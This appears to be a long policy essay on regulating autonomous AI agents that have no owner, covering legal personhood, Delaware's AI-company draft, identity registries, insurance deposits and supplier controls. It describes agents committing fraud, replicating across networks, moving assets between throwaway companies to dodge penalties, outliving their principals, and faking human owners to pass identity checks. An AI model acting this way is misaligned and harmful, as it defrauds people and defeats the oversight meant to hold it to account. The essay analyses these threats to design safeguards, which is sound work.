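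The third premise can be tested on the earlier example of a freelance agent that can clear $17 a day honestly or commit a fraud worth 60 − 1,000p dollars a day, where p is the daily probability of losing its $1,000 savings. If it decides by money alone, it prefers fraud to honest work when p is below 4.3%. With honest work banned, it prefers fraud to doing nothing when p is below 6%. The ban therefore moves it from honest work to fraud only when p is between 4.3% and 6%. If agents earn only subsistence pay, as Ball himself forecasts, this range is smaller, because an agent that earns almost nothing from honest work gives up almost nothing by turning to fraud.

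Exclusion could still increase crime overall. Suppose that without a ban there would be 1,000 independent agents, 100 of them criminal. A ban that cut the total to 300 but turned half of those to crime would raise the number of criminal agents to 150. A ban that cut the total to 100 would not raise it, even if every remaining agent was criminal. Nobody knows which case is more realistic. An agent without work can also run out of money and stop running, which is acceptable for software in a way that starvation is not for people.

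Ball's argument is much stronger against a ban on trading with existing agents than against a ban on releasing new ones. A release ban would reduce the number of future agents without making it harder for current ones to work lawfully. Ball might accept such a ban, since he thinks people may come to regard deliberate release as a crime.

### Raccoons, dogs and wolves

Hu and Fangting's comparison of abandoned agents with feral animals suggests looking at wildlife law, which combines bans with plans for when they fail. A 2014 EU regulation on invasive species bans keeping, breeding, selling or releasing listed species, including the raccoon. It also requires governments to watch for new arrivals, eradicate them before they spread, and contain species already too widespread to eradicate. Officials can trap a raccoon without proving that it intended harm or identifying who released it.

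That approach suits a population of agents that copy themselves, since early removal does the most good. It is harder to apply to software, because a trapper can recognise a raccoon on sight, but an agent with no principal looks the same as one with a hidden owner. Deleting the wrong one would destroy somebody's property. Wildlife law also offers a raccoon no incentive to behave well, and an agent might respond to one.

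Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors propose such an incentive, modeled on how medieval England treated dogs and wolves. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), they sort agents by danger and by domesticity, meaning how closely an agent is tied to an owner. A Pomeranian is fairly safe and has an owner, while a wolf is dangerous and wild. On this scheme, the travel agent whose firm closed is like a stray Pomeranian, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were more like a dangerous dog with a careless owner.

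The Charter of the Forest of 1217 regulated dogs through their owners. People living in the royal forests had to have their dogs' front claws cut so the dogs couldn't chase the king's deer, and paid three shillings if an inspector found a dog with its claws intact. Boddy and his co-authors similarly propose that every agent with a principal carry a "digital collar" identifying the principal and describing what the agent can do.

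An agent with no identifiable principal could become a corporation. To use the open network, it would need assets or insurance to pay for any harm it did. One paper suggests that wild agents might incorporate to get access, and calls this self-domestication.

Insurance would screen agents as well as compensate victims. The freelance agent makes a profit of about $6,200 a year. If insurers expected one such agent in 50 to do $1 million of harm in a given year, they would have to charge each agent at least $20,000, which none could afford. If they expected one in 500, the premium could be as low as $2,000. Insurers would therefore have a reason to monitor the agents they cover, which is one of the jobs a principal does. At first they would have no claims records and would probably charge harmless agents too much.

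Permission to be online is a weak inducement to incorporate. A lawful agent that rents its server needs that permission, but one that runs on stolen computers uses their owners' connections. The most dangerous agents would therefore have the least reason to incorporate. Incorporation is more promising as a way to separate harmless agents from dangerous ones, so that enforcers can concentrate on the latter.

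### A defendant without a person's rights

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties. Humans are natural persons, and companies are juristic persons, which the law creates for convenience. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note in *The Rights Monster* that legal scholars usually trace the idea of a juristic person to Pope Innocent IV, who explained in about 1250 how a monastery could hold rights although it had no soul.

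A limited legal personality would let people sue an agent, and let courts fine it and require it to carry insurance. It need not include a right to vote or a right not to be deleted. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a government can dissolve an AI-run corporation because the state created it, but has no such power over a natural person. Limited personality also does not require the agent to be conscious, just as a bank can be sued without being conscious.

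But the two can't be separated completely. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person and owes damages, which is "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. An agent can pay a fine only if it can own money, and its ownership means little unless other people have to respect it. Limited rights can also grow. American corporations began with the powers they needed for trade and have since won constitutional protection for their political spending. Hoel and Aguirre describe almost any right for AI as the start of a slippery slope.

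Legislators have considered both granting and refusing legal personhood to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not take up the proposal. In the United States, Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022 and Utah followed in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that both laws stop courts and agencies from recognising AI, animals or nature as persons. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who think that refusing personhood to autonomous agents would at best be a "chauvinistic preservation of a special status" for biological creatures.

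The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of American voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The institute campaigns against AI personhood, and the question combined rights with personhood. Someone who rejects rights for AI might still want a cheated shop to be able to sue an agent for its money.

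### Delaware's AI-run company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, may be the first American state to test a company with a legally recognised AI manager. Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that the plan was set out by Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the state's Secretary of State, and John Nay, the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai. Stan cautions that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and that Nay founded the firm building it.

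The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, calls the new entity an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would run the business, and the AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would have exactly one member, who is the equivalent of a sole shareholder. During the trial, the member would have to be a Delaware company or similar organisation, and could not be another AIC. The member would:

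- supply the starting capital and add more when the AIC needs it;
- replace the AI agent if the company loses it, and run the business in the meantime;
- swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent.

An AIC's agent is therefore a delegated agent. If the member dissolves or goes bankrupt, the AIC has no member and must close, so its agent could not lawfully keep it going after losing its principal. The travel firm's agent would have lost its company on the day the firm dissolved. Somebody would still have had to switch off the software. The draft provides only that a representative of the last member "may" wind up the company's affairs, though a court could appoint someone if nobody came forward.

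The draft would help victims in other ways. Courts would presume that an agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that a prudent person would foresee. The bicycle shop's lawyer could then sue for fraud without finding a human who meant to deceive her client. The member would not normally owe the AIC's debts, but it would have to keep the company's assets above its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. Creditors could enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty could make the member pay the shops' whole $1 million. A court might read it more narrowly, since the draft also gives the member limited liability. A member with no money couldn't pay under either reading.

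Each test could last up to two years, and the law would expire after three. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that the state would not have to disclose many of the records that participants submit. She reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature, where it would need three-fifths of each house. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, writes that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

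Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promoted what he calls non-human corporations, but his government's bill also keeps people involved by requiring a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). Neither plan would give legal standing to an agent that nobody owns.

### Whether rights could make cooperation pay

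Karsten Brensing (2026) goes further and argues for limited legal personhood, on the grounds that structured cooperation between people and AI systems is a more lasting basis for governance than control. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development and has no results yet.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that giving AI systems rights would protect people. They focus on future systems with their own long-term goals and enough power to threaten humanity. They model the relationship between these systems and humans as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

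Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks first gets 5 and its victim gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whether it expects peace (5 instead of 3) or an attack (1 instead of 0), so both attack. Now suppose that AI systems can own property and enforce contracts, and that future trade adds 3 to the value of peace for each side. Peace is now worth 6, so neither side gains by breaking it.

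Salib and Goldstein would therefore give such systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They think that only protecting an AI system from needless harm, as the law does for some animals, would do little for human safety, because the system would have no continuing gains from trade to lose.

In the numerical example, however, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Rights make peace possible, but each side also has to trust the other to keep it. The gains from trade may not last, because a system that no longer needs anything from people has less to lose by ending the peace. The argument also has little bearing on weak agents. People don't need a peace agreement with an agent such as a film archive if they could shut it down by persuading its host to delete it.

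### Personhood as a shield

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), argue that AI agents should not become legal persons, however closely they resemble human agents, because humans are responsible for what the AI does. Their argument is convincing for delegated agents, because the law can already hold somebody responsible. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that people could hide behind an artificial person. For example, a car maker might argue that the car itself should pay.

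Legislators could block that defence, as California did with AB 316, in force since January 2026. Markovic says the law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. With a similar rule, victims could sue an AI that had legal personhood as well as the people who developed, modified or used it. Desai and Riedl's argument is also less useful when an agent has no principal and victims can't find whoever released it.

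The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a larger fear, that a country's people "could in effect be ruled by non-human corporations". The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that corporations already behave as non-human intelligences, pursuing profit whatever the damage to human life. This is partly true, but an ordinary corporation depends on people who can refuse an order, report a crime or go to prison.

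### Punishing something that can copy itself

Hoel and Aguirre focus on that last difference. They use the term "machine corporations", or M-corps, for companies run only by AI systems. As Markovic describes their argument, an M-corp will break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while managers of a human-run competitor also have to consider prison. They imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files lawsuits, moves its assets to sister companies and sets up new ones. State bans on AI personhood wouldn't prevent this, because an M-corp is legally an ordinary company run by software.

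*Human Indignity* (2018) contains an earlier version of the objection, describing a "suicidal corporation" that carries out another company's illegal plan and then ceases to exist. Human criminals also use throwaway companies, but they need someone to run each one, whereas an agent can supply a trained manager by copying a file.

Dissolution alone is a weak penalty for such an agent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats the state's power to dissolve a corporation as a solution to the off-switch problem, but dissolving a company removes only its legal existence. The software keeps running until somebody deletes it or cuts off its computing power. Suppose an agent uses companies to commit fraud, clears $60 a day, and loses each company after 20 days on average. If a replacement costs $100 to register, it brings in $1,200 on average and leaves the agent with $1,100.

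A fine does little more, because a court can collect only what the company still has, and the agent can move its earnings every night. A deposit that the agent can't touch works better. If the agent had to leave $5,000 with an insurer or a court, and lost the money on a finding of fraud, each company would cost it $3,900 more than it earned, however many copies it made. Honest agents would eventually get their deposits back, although one clearing $17 a day would need about ten months to earn the money. The Delaware draft, by contrast, requires minimum capital in cash or easily sold securities and excludes cash in a restricted account, so an agent expecting a fine might be able to move the money first. The member would then have to replace it, but an agent without a member couldn't count on that.

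Sources disagree about whether losing money would deter an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) doubts that courts can readily punish AI systems, because they lack human-like bodies and feelings. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that an agent needs only a goal to be deterred. Since it needs resources to pursue that goal, a competent agent will avoid conduct likely to lose it more resources than it gains.

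Even so, a court has to punish the right agent. If 96 copies with the same goal hold $1,000 each, taking everything from one costs the group about 1% of its money. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Its AI managers must use a digital certificate for every legally valid action. Because the A-corp holds the money and computing power, its managers have a reason to give the certificate only to systems that share their goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave, over time, like a single agent that responds to penalties. But the same competition could favour A-corps that are good at hiding assets from courts.

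Law could also make debts follow copies. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) compares three sets of rules for a copied agent:

- **A new supplier** owns its skills, does its own jobs and collects its own pay. If the fraudulent wholesaler copied itself under this rule, the copy could presumably start trading with no debts.
- **A temporary worker** has no account and disappears after each job. The owner of the original collects the payment, while the worker bears the duty to do the job properly. A customer with a complaint might find nobody left to answer it.
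- **A successor** inherits the original's standing commitments but not its money. If those included refunds, the 25 bicycle shops could pursue every copy that the wholesaler made after cheating them.

The paper searched existing law, including contracts, agency and corporate succession, and found no complete equivalent of the successor rule. Its simulation shows that a computer can carry out all three sets of rules, but doesn't test their drawbacks. A court applying the successor rule would need proof that one agent was a copy of another. Matching weights would prove little, because thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same open-weight model. Matching memories or passwords would be better evidence, but an agent could change both.

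Hoel and Aguirre would avoid much of this by requiring every company to name a person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. This would in effect ban independent agents from acting through companies. Markovic reports that they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from selling their names as the responsible human. The second problem may be easier to solve than it looks if the penalties are severe. Someone who takes $500 a month to sign the forms has little reason to care what the agent does. If she could go to prison for its frauds, she would want to read its records and be able to stop it, and so would become its principal.

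## Identifying agents and controlling what they can reach

Nobody can give an independent agent an order that it has to follow, but courts and regulators can give orders to the companies it depends on for servers, payments and accounts. A government could therefore regulate these suppliers instead of the agent. The suppliers would need to tell which agents have a principal, so most proposals of this kind also include an agent identifier. This is a persistent, checkable mark that ties an agent's actions to a responsible party or to the agent's own record.

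### What suppliers could refuse

| What the agent needs | Who could refuse it | What refusal would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies and developers of closed models | Renting servers and using the most capable models | Stolen computers, decentralised networks and small open-weight models |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and issuers of digital currencies | Taking ordinary money from customers | Direct payments between wallets in currencies that no company can freeze |
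| Accounts | Job sites, marketplaces, email providers and social networks | Advertising and finding most customers | Accounts belonging to people the agent has hired or robbed |
| Network access | Internet providers, sellers of web addresses and companies that filter their own traffic | Running a website under a stable name and dealing with companies that filter | Other people's connections |
| Physical equipment | Makers, owners and operators of machines | Driving a bulldozer or running a laboratory robot | Hired people and machines with weak security |

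Refusals by customers hurt an agent more than refusals by hosting companies, because it needs many customers but only one host. If 95% of hosting companies turned away agents with no principal, an agent could rent from the other 5% and be hardly worse off. But if job sites that check identity controlled 60% of the work, the freelance agent from the earlier examples would get two jobs a day instead of five, and would lose money. Identity checks that cover only part of the market could therefore bankrupt an agent that does honest work, while an agent that lives by theft would lose much less.

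If an agent is a program on a blockchain, refusing to deal with it may be the only way left to control it, and Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the businesses that deal with it. Websites can stop listing the agent's services, and a company that issues a digital currency can freeze any of that currency the agent holds.

Control over computing power may not last, because a cloud company cannot cut off an agent that runs on a device such as a delivery drone. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence about defended networks. But they expect models small enough to run on ordinary internet-connected devices to be able to do the same by the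 end of 2026, and they list vehicles, drones and walking robots among the devices whose chips could run a replicating model.

The case for refusing agents access is strongest for physical equipment, where mistakes are hard to undo. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he doesn't want independent agents to buy up the houses on his block and bulldoze them. He suggests that any agent might be skilled enough to drive the bulldozer, but only one with a responsible human behind it should have permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes putting that permission in a dedicated chip, beneath the software that an intruder might take over, so that withdrawing permission stops the machine. The chip wouldn't stop an intruder from using the machine's processor to run a model, and the proposal wouldn't cover machines already on building sites that lack it.

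Suppliers also need a reason to turn away a customer who pays. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) describes a workshop where participants expected platforms to demand strict proof of identity if they were liable for what agents did on them. The participants expected people to be slow to adopt agents if customers were liable instead. Identifiers and liability work best together, because liability gives a host a reason to check its customers and identifiers make the check easier.

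### One booking, from issue to revocation

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, sets out a detailed identifier scheme called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. Suppose the travel firm is still in business and uses AULA. The prices and limits in this example are invented.

1. **Issue.** The firm registers its agent with an independent registry, which confirms who the firm is and records it as the owner. The firm also writes a mandate that lets the agent book flights and hotels up to €1,500. The agent receives a credential, a small file containing these limits and an expiry time. The file has a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the issuer can produce.
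2. **Presentation.** The agent asks a hotel in Lisbon for two nights at €180 each and attaches the credential.
3. **Checking.** Software on the firm's side compares the request with the mandate before the request goes out. The hotel's software then checks the signature, the expiry time and the price, and looks for any notice that the firm has cancelled the credential. It can do this without contacting the firm.
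4. **Logging.** The firm and the hotel keep matching records of the booking. The public registry records only the agent's registration and changes in its ownership or legal status, so a competitor can't use it to read the firm's travel plans.
5. **Revocation.** When the firm no longer wants the agent to act for it, it cancels the credential. The system passes the cancellation to companies that deal with the agent. It also cancels the credentials of any agents working under it, since those derive from the first one.

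A hotel that misses the cancellation will accept the credential until it expires, so the expiry time limits the damage. If the agent books €1,000 of travel a day and the firm cancels at a random moment, then on average a 30-day credential has 15 days left, enough for €15,000 of bookings, while a 24-hour one has half a day left, enough for €500. The firm might have to pay for those bookings, because under the common law a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to people who haven't heard that the authority has ended.

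A short expiry time would also have stopped the orphaned travel agent. Its credential would have lapsed within a day of the firm's closure, and in March the hotel would have refused the booking. But this works only if a person has to renew the credential. If a prepaid server renews it automatically every night, the agent's credential stays valid long after the firm has closed. AULA's optional "call-home" rule, which requires an agent to make contact at set intervals, would have the same weakness if a machine answered the call.

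Each entry in the log contains a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. However, the chain can't be used to detect actions that were never logged. The record is complete only if everything the agent sends has to pass through the logging software.

AULA is still a design. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that its claims about preventing particular failures need formal proof, and it leaves measurements of speed and reliability to a later paper. A company called Nooriam developed two of AULA's protocols and would presumably profit if governments made registration compulsory.

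### Marking the agent or marking its model

Ball wants every agent to have an identity that lasts, in the way that an American keeps one Social Security number for life. He has three requirements:

- **Anonymous speech for humans.** People should still be able to run anonymous social media accounts. The system could confirm that a human created an account without revealing which human. Ball would not allow the same anonymity to someone who rents computing power on a large scale or orders synthetic genetic material.
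- **Agents tied to users.** Anyone who deals with a person's agent should be able to see whose agent it is. Ball would make this compulsory in many cases.
- **Separate identifiers for agents without users.** A lawful independent agent could trade under its own number. If it turned to crime, companies would blacklist it and freeze whatever it owned.

He leaves open whether the number should identify a single agent or the family of models it runs on.

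Giving each agent its own identification number confines punishment to the offender, but the offender may be able to discard its number. If numbers are free, a blacklisted agent can copy its software and notes to another server and register the copy as a new agent. A registry could charge for each number or require a deposit, although honest agents would have to pay too.

Marking the model family prevents this escape, because the copy runs on the same model. Ball imagines that one criminal agent could get every independent agent on its model blacklisted worldwide. He expects AI systems to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and thinks the threat of collective punishment would give those systems a reason to align their successors well.

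Ball adds that the threshold would probably have to be much higher than one crime, and arithmetic supports him. If each independent agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing a crime in a given year, a model with 100 such agents has about a 10% chance that at least one will do so, and a model with 10,000 is virtually certain to have one. Any threshold based on the number of crimes would therefore ban popular models and spare obscure ones whose agents are just as likely to commit crimes, so the registry would have to use a crime rate per agent.

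A rate would still leave other problems. People can retrain an open-weight model until nobody can be sure which family it belongs to. A company could run a rival's model for criminal purposes to get the rival's customers blacklisted. And collective punishment influences an agent only if its own goal depends on what happens to other agents with the same model, and the archive's goal of keeping silent films online doesn't depend on that. An individual number backed by a deposit seems the better starting point, and suppliers could also consider the model's record.

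### Admitting independent agents or refusing them

Ball would give a lawful independent agent a number, but AULA's registry accepts no agent whose ownership is unclear, so an agent that somebody set up to act for itself could never register. An agent that lost its principal later would lose its authority when its credential expired or it failed to check in. Every company using the system would then refuse to deal with it.

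The film archive couldn't register under AULA because its founder gave up all claim to it, so a host that admitted only registered agents would take it offline, although it has harmed nobody. The same rule would have saved the 25 bicycle shops $1 million, because no payment service using AULA would have opened an account for the wholesaler in 2027. Under Ball's system, the wholesaler would have had a number and a four-year history of honest trade. If the complaints had led to a blacklisting after five shops had paid, the loss would have been $200,000.

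So the choice depends partly on how many independent agents resemble the archive, and on how many would turn to crime if no one would deal with them openly. Ball uses this risk of crime to argue against a total ban. AULA amounts to such a ban, enforced by companies.

The designs also put pressure on different parties. Under Ball's, an independent agent risks losing its access to honest customers. AULA leaves such an agent with nothing to lose and instead puts pressure on owners, since an agent soon becomes worthless once nobody answers for it. A developer who released a swarm of agents hoping to live off the proceeds wouldn't earn much, but that would do little to stop someone who releases agents out of conviction.

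The two rules need much the same machinery, however. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that AULA could attach duties to an agent itself, without changing AULA's structure, if the law came to recognise agents as persons. It also describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's three-tier registration scheme. The lowest tier only gives an agent a number that makes it visible to the legal system, while higher tiers record a responsible deployer and add a bond. A tiered registry would let each supplier set its own rule. A web host might accept an ownerless agent with a number, a deposit and a clean record, while a hospital or a seller of synthetic genetic material might accept only agents with a principal. Others might insist on incorporation. This seems better than applying either rule everywhere, because a host that wrongly trusts a film archive risks far less than a hospital that wrongly trusts a stranger's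 agent.

### What exists so far

The official schemes are for agents that have a principal. US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee that month, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, is mainly about competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to admit people's agents on the same terms as the people themselves. In exchange, companies that provide agents would have to register with the FTC, which could deregister them for breaking their duties to users. A platform could turn away an agent if its provider hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the customer has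 withdrawn consent. Agents would also have to keep real-time records of what they do for their users.

None of this would cover an agent without a principal. The draft applies only to an agent "expressly authorized by a user" whose authority the user can revoke. Its registry lists providers, not individual agents, and the FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the list as a way for people to establish human ownership. An agent that nobody owns couldn't use the access the bill creates, but it might still reach the platform. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a browser and appear to the platform as the user. An independent agent could do the same with an account in a made-up name.

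Estonia, whose residents already use digital identities, plans to give AI assistants their own identification numbers. Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced the plan in June (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). An assistant usually logs in as its user and can reach everything the user can. A separate number would let the user grant it less access and let others trace what it did. By November, *Law at the Speed of AI* listed Estonia as testing such numbers, and found that no national digital identity system in force had been extended to agents. Estonia's plan covers assistants that act for a person, so it would exclude an independent agent. A draft law in Vietnam would also give software an electronic identity, but would link it to the software's owner or lawful manager.

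On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, started the Agent Name Service, which is meant to help people trace a misbehaving agent to the human who launched it. Lopez compares it to the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of web addresses, which together with security certificates helps people verify who is behind a website. If an agent has no principal, the service might help the bicycle shop's lawyer find someone to sue, but it wouldn't help her find anyone who could stop the agent. Lopez asks what people should do once an agent no longer belongs to anyone.

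He proposes a credit system for AI, which has not been implemented. It is the only one of these schemes aimed at agents that nobody owns. Credit records work for people because lenders share what they know about borrowers' pasts, and they charge people with bad records more or refuse to lend to them. An agent's record could likewise help a host or customer decide whether to deal with it, without anyone having to find its maker or settle whether it is conscious.

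The bicycle-parts wholesaler shows where such a record would fail. After four years of honest trade, its score would have been excellent on the day it began to cheat. Suppose its good name would have earned it $6,200 a year in honest profit for another five years, or $31,000 in all. It could take $40,000 from a single shop. A good record protects customers only while an agent has more to lose than it can steal, so the shops would still have needed to limit how much they paid in advance. An agent that could start again under a new number would also escape its bad record.

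### Agents outside the system

An agent can avoid all these checks by dealing only with people and machines that don't make them. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts this, and also that AULA wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer. AULA's benefits would grow as a larger share of agents joined, so the paper argues for registration before unregistered agents become common. It also argues that unregistered agents have fewer opportunities each time another company starts to check. A company can start checking without waiting for others. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, runs a company's agents in a sealed environment and routes every connection they open through a supervising program, which could refuse contact with any agent that had no valid registration.

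This works well for agents that need many honest customers but poorly for ransomware, whose victims do not choose to deal with it. Registration would still help ransomware investigators by letting them set aside agents whose owners they can contact. It might also raise the takedown rate, since a host could remove an unregistered agent without first proving that it had done harm.

Some countries may see a business opportunity in hosting agents that others turn away. Shipping has had this problem for a century. Every merchant ship must register somewhere, and many owners choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, partly because it costs less. Other countries respond by inspecting foreign ships in their ports and detaining unsafe ones. Banks and cloud companies could similarly refuse to deal with foreign hosts that don't check their customers. But a ship has to enter a port to deliver its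 cargo, while an agent abroad can send a translation or a phishing email over the ordinary internet. Blocking payments would hurt an agent that sells translations more than one that sends phishing emails. Blocking all traffic from a careless host would stop both, but it would also cut off the host's innocent customers.

### The cost to privacy

An agent can most easily evade a rule about agents by passing as a person. A registry of agents therefore creates pressure to check people too, and Ball says that human users would also need unique identifiers.

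His requirements can also conflict. Suppose a nurse wants to expose dangerous practices at her hospital and has her agent post the documents. She should then be anonymous as a human speaker but traceable as the user of an agent. The system could prove to the website that the agent has a registered user and reveal her name only on a court's order. But somebody would have to keep the record linking the number to her name, and her employer might get that order or a thief might copy the record. AULA would let people search the registry by agent and not by owner's name, which would reduce casual snooping but wouldn't remove the link.

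India's Supreme Court has limited a similar scheme. It upheld Aadhaar, the country's biometric identity system, but struck down its compulsory use by private companies. In the United States, Ball expects a project led by the federal government to fail, because he thinks the government is incompetent and the public distrusts federal identification. He thinks a new company or non-profit may have to build the system, with government as a partner. A private operator would need oversight too, because advertisers would pay a great deal for a record of what everyone's agents buy.

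Identifiers could sometimes improve privacy. An employee who gives an assistant her password today gives it access to her mail, calendar and bank account all at once. A credential that only permits hotel bookings would reveal less, and the hotel would need to know only that somebody will pay. The greater danger is requiring credentials for activities, such as reading and posting, where nobody needs to know who is responsible.

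### False owners

Any system that admits only agents with human owners gives agents without one an incentive to invent an owner. Hu and Fangting explore this problem through a fictional inheritance standard, which requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When an owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

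The story develops as a contest in which one side writes rules and the other attacks them. The attackers first target the proof of death. They bribe witnesses to declare a living woman dead, and the system hands her agents to somebody else. They also suppress reports of real deaths to keep collecting a dead owner's income. Worst of all, if a valuable agent passes automatically to an heir when its owner dies, the heir has a reason to kill her.

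The defenders require more witnesses, a waiting period in which the supposedly dead can object, and biometric checks on owners and heirs. These measures work, so more and more things come to require a verified human identity. In the last round, an agent satisfies the rules on paper, with an owner that Hu and Fangting call "a costume the agent is wearing". The agent buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, presents a new wallet of its own as a human heir, and inherits itself.

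A stronger check on who owns an agent can make faking an owner profitable if it leads more companies to trust the result. Suppose a weak check costs $200 to fool, and passing it gets an agent a social media account worth $100. Faking an owner loses money. The registry then introduces a check that costs $5,000 to fool. Banks, cloud companies and equipment makers start to rely on it because it is so good, and a verified owner is now worth $20,000 to an agent. Faking an owner is now profitable, even though the new check costs 25 times as much to fool.

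Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between faking and verifying humans never ends, because the only response to a fake human is a stronger test of humanity. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. They played both sides in dialogue with language models and had no data on what forgery costs, and in the example a check that cost $25,000 to fool would have worked. Agents on an open blockchain can also ignore their standard, whereas a bank could not ignore a law requiring it to verify owners.

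The people an agent hires are also a weak point in its plan. A real person has to appear at the biometric check, so the registry then has a record of someone the police can find. She may not have known what she was signing up for, like some people who let criminals use their bank accounts, and punishing her would then be unfair. But she could tell investigators who paid her and how, and her registration could be cancelled along with every agent attached to it.

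A registry can also reduce the reward for faking an owner, instead of strengthening the check, by limiting how many agents one person can vouch for. Without a limit, a single false owner would cover all 96 copies of the agent in the earlier example. With a limit of ten, the agent would need ten false owners, and each would be another chance for somebody to notice. The limit would be inconvenient for a company with ten thousand agents, so companies could register agents in their own name after a much closer inspection than any individual would face.
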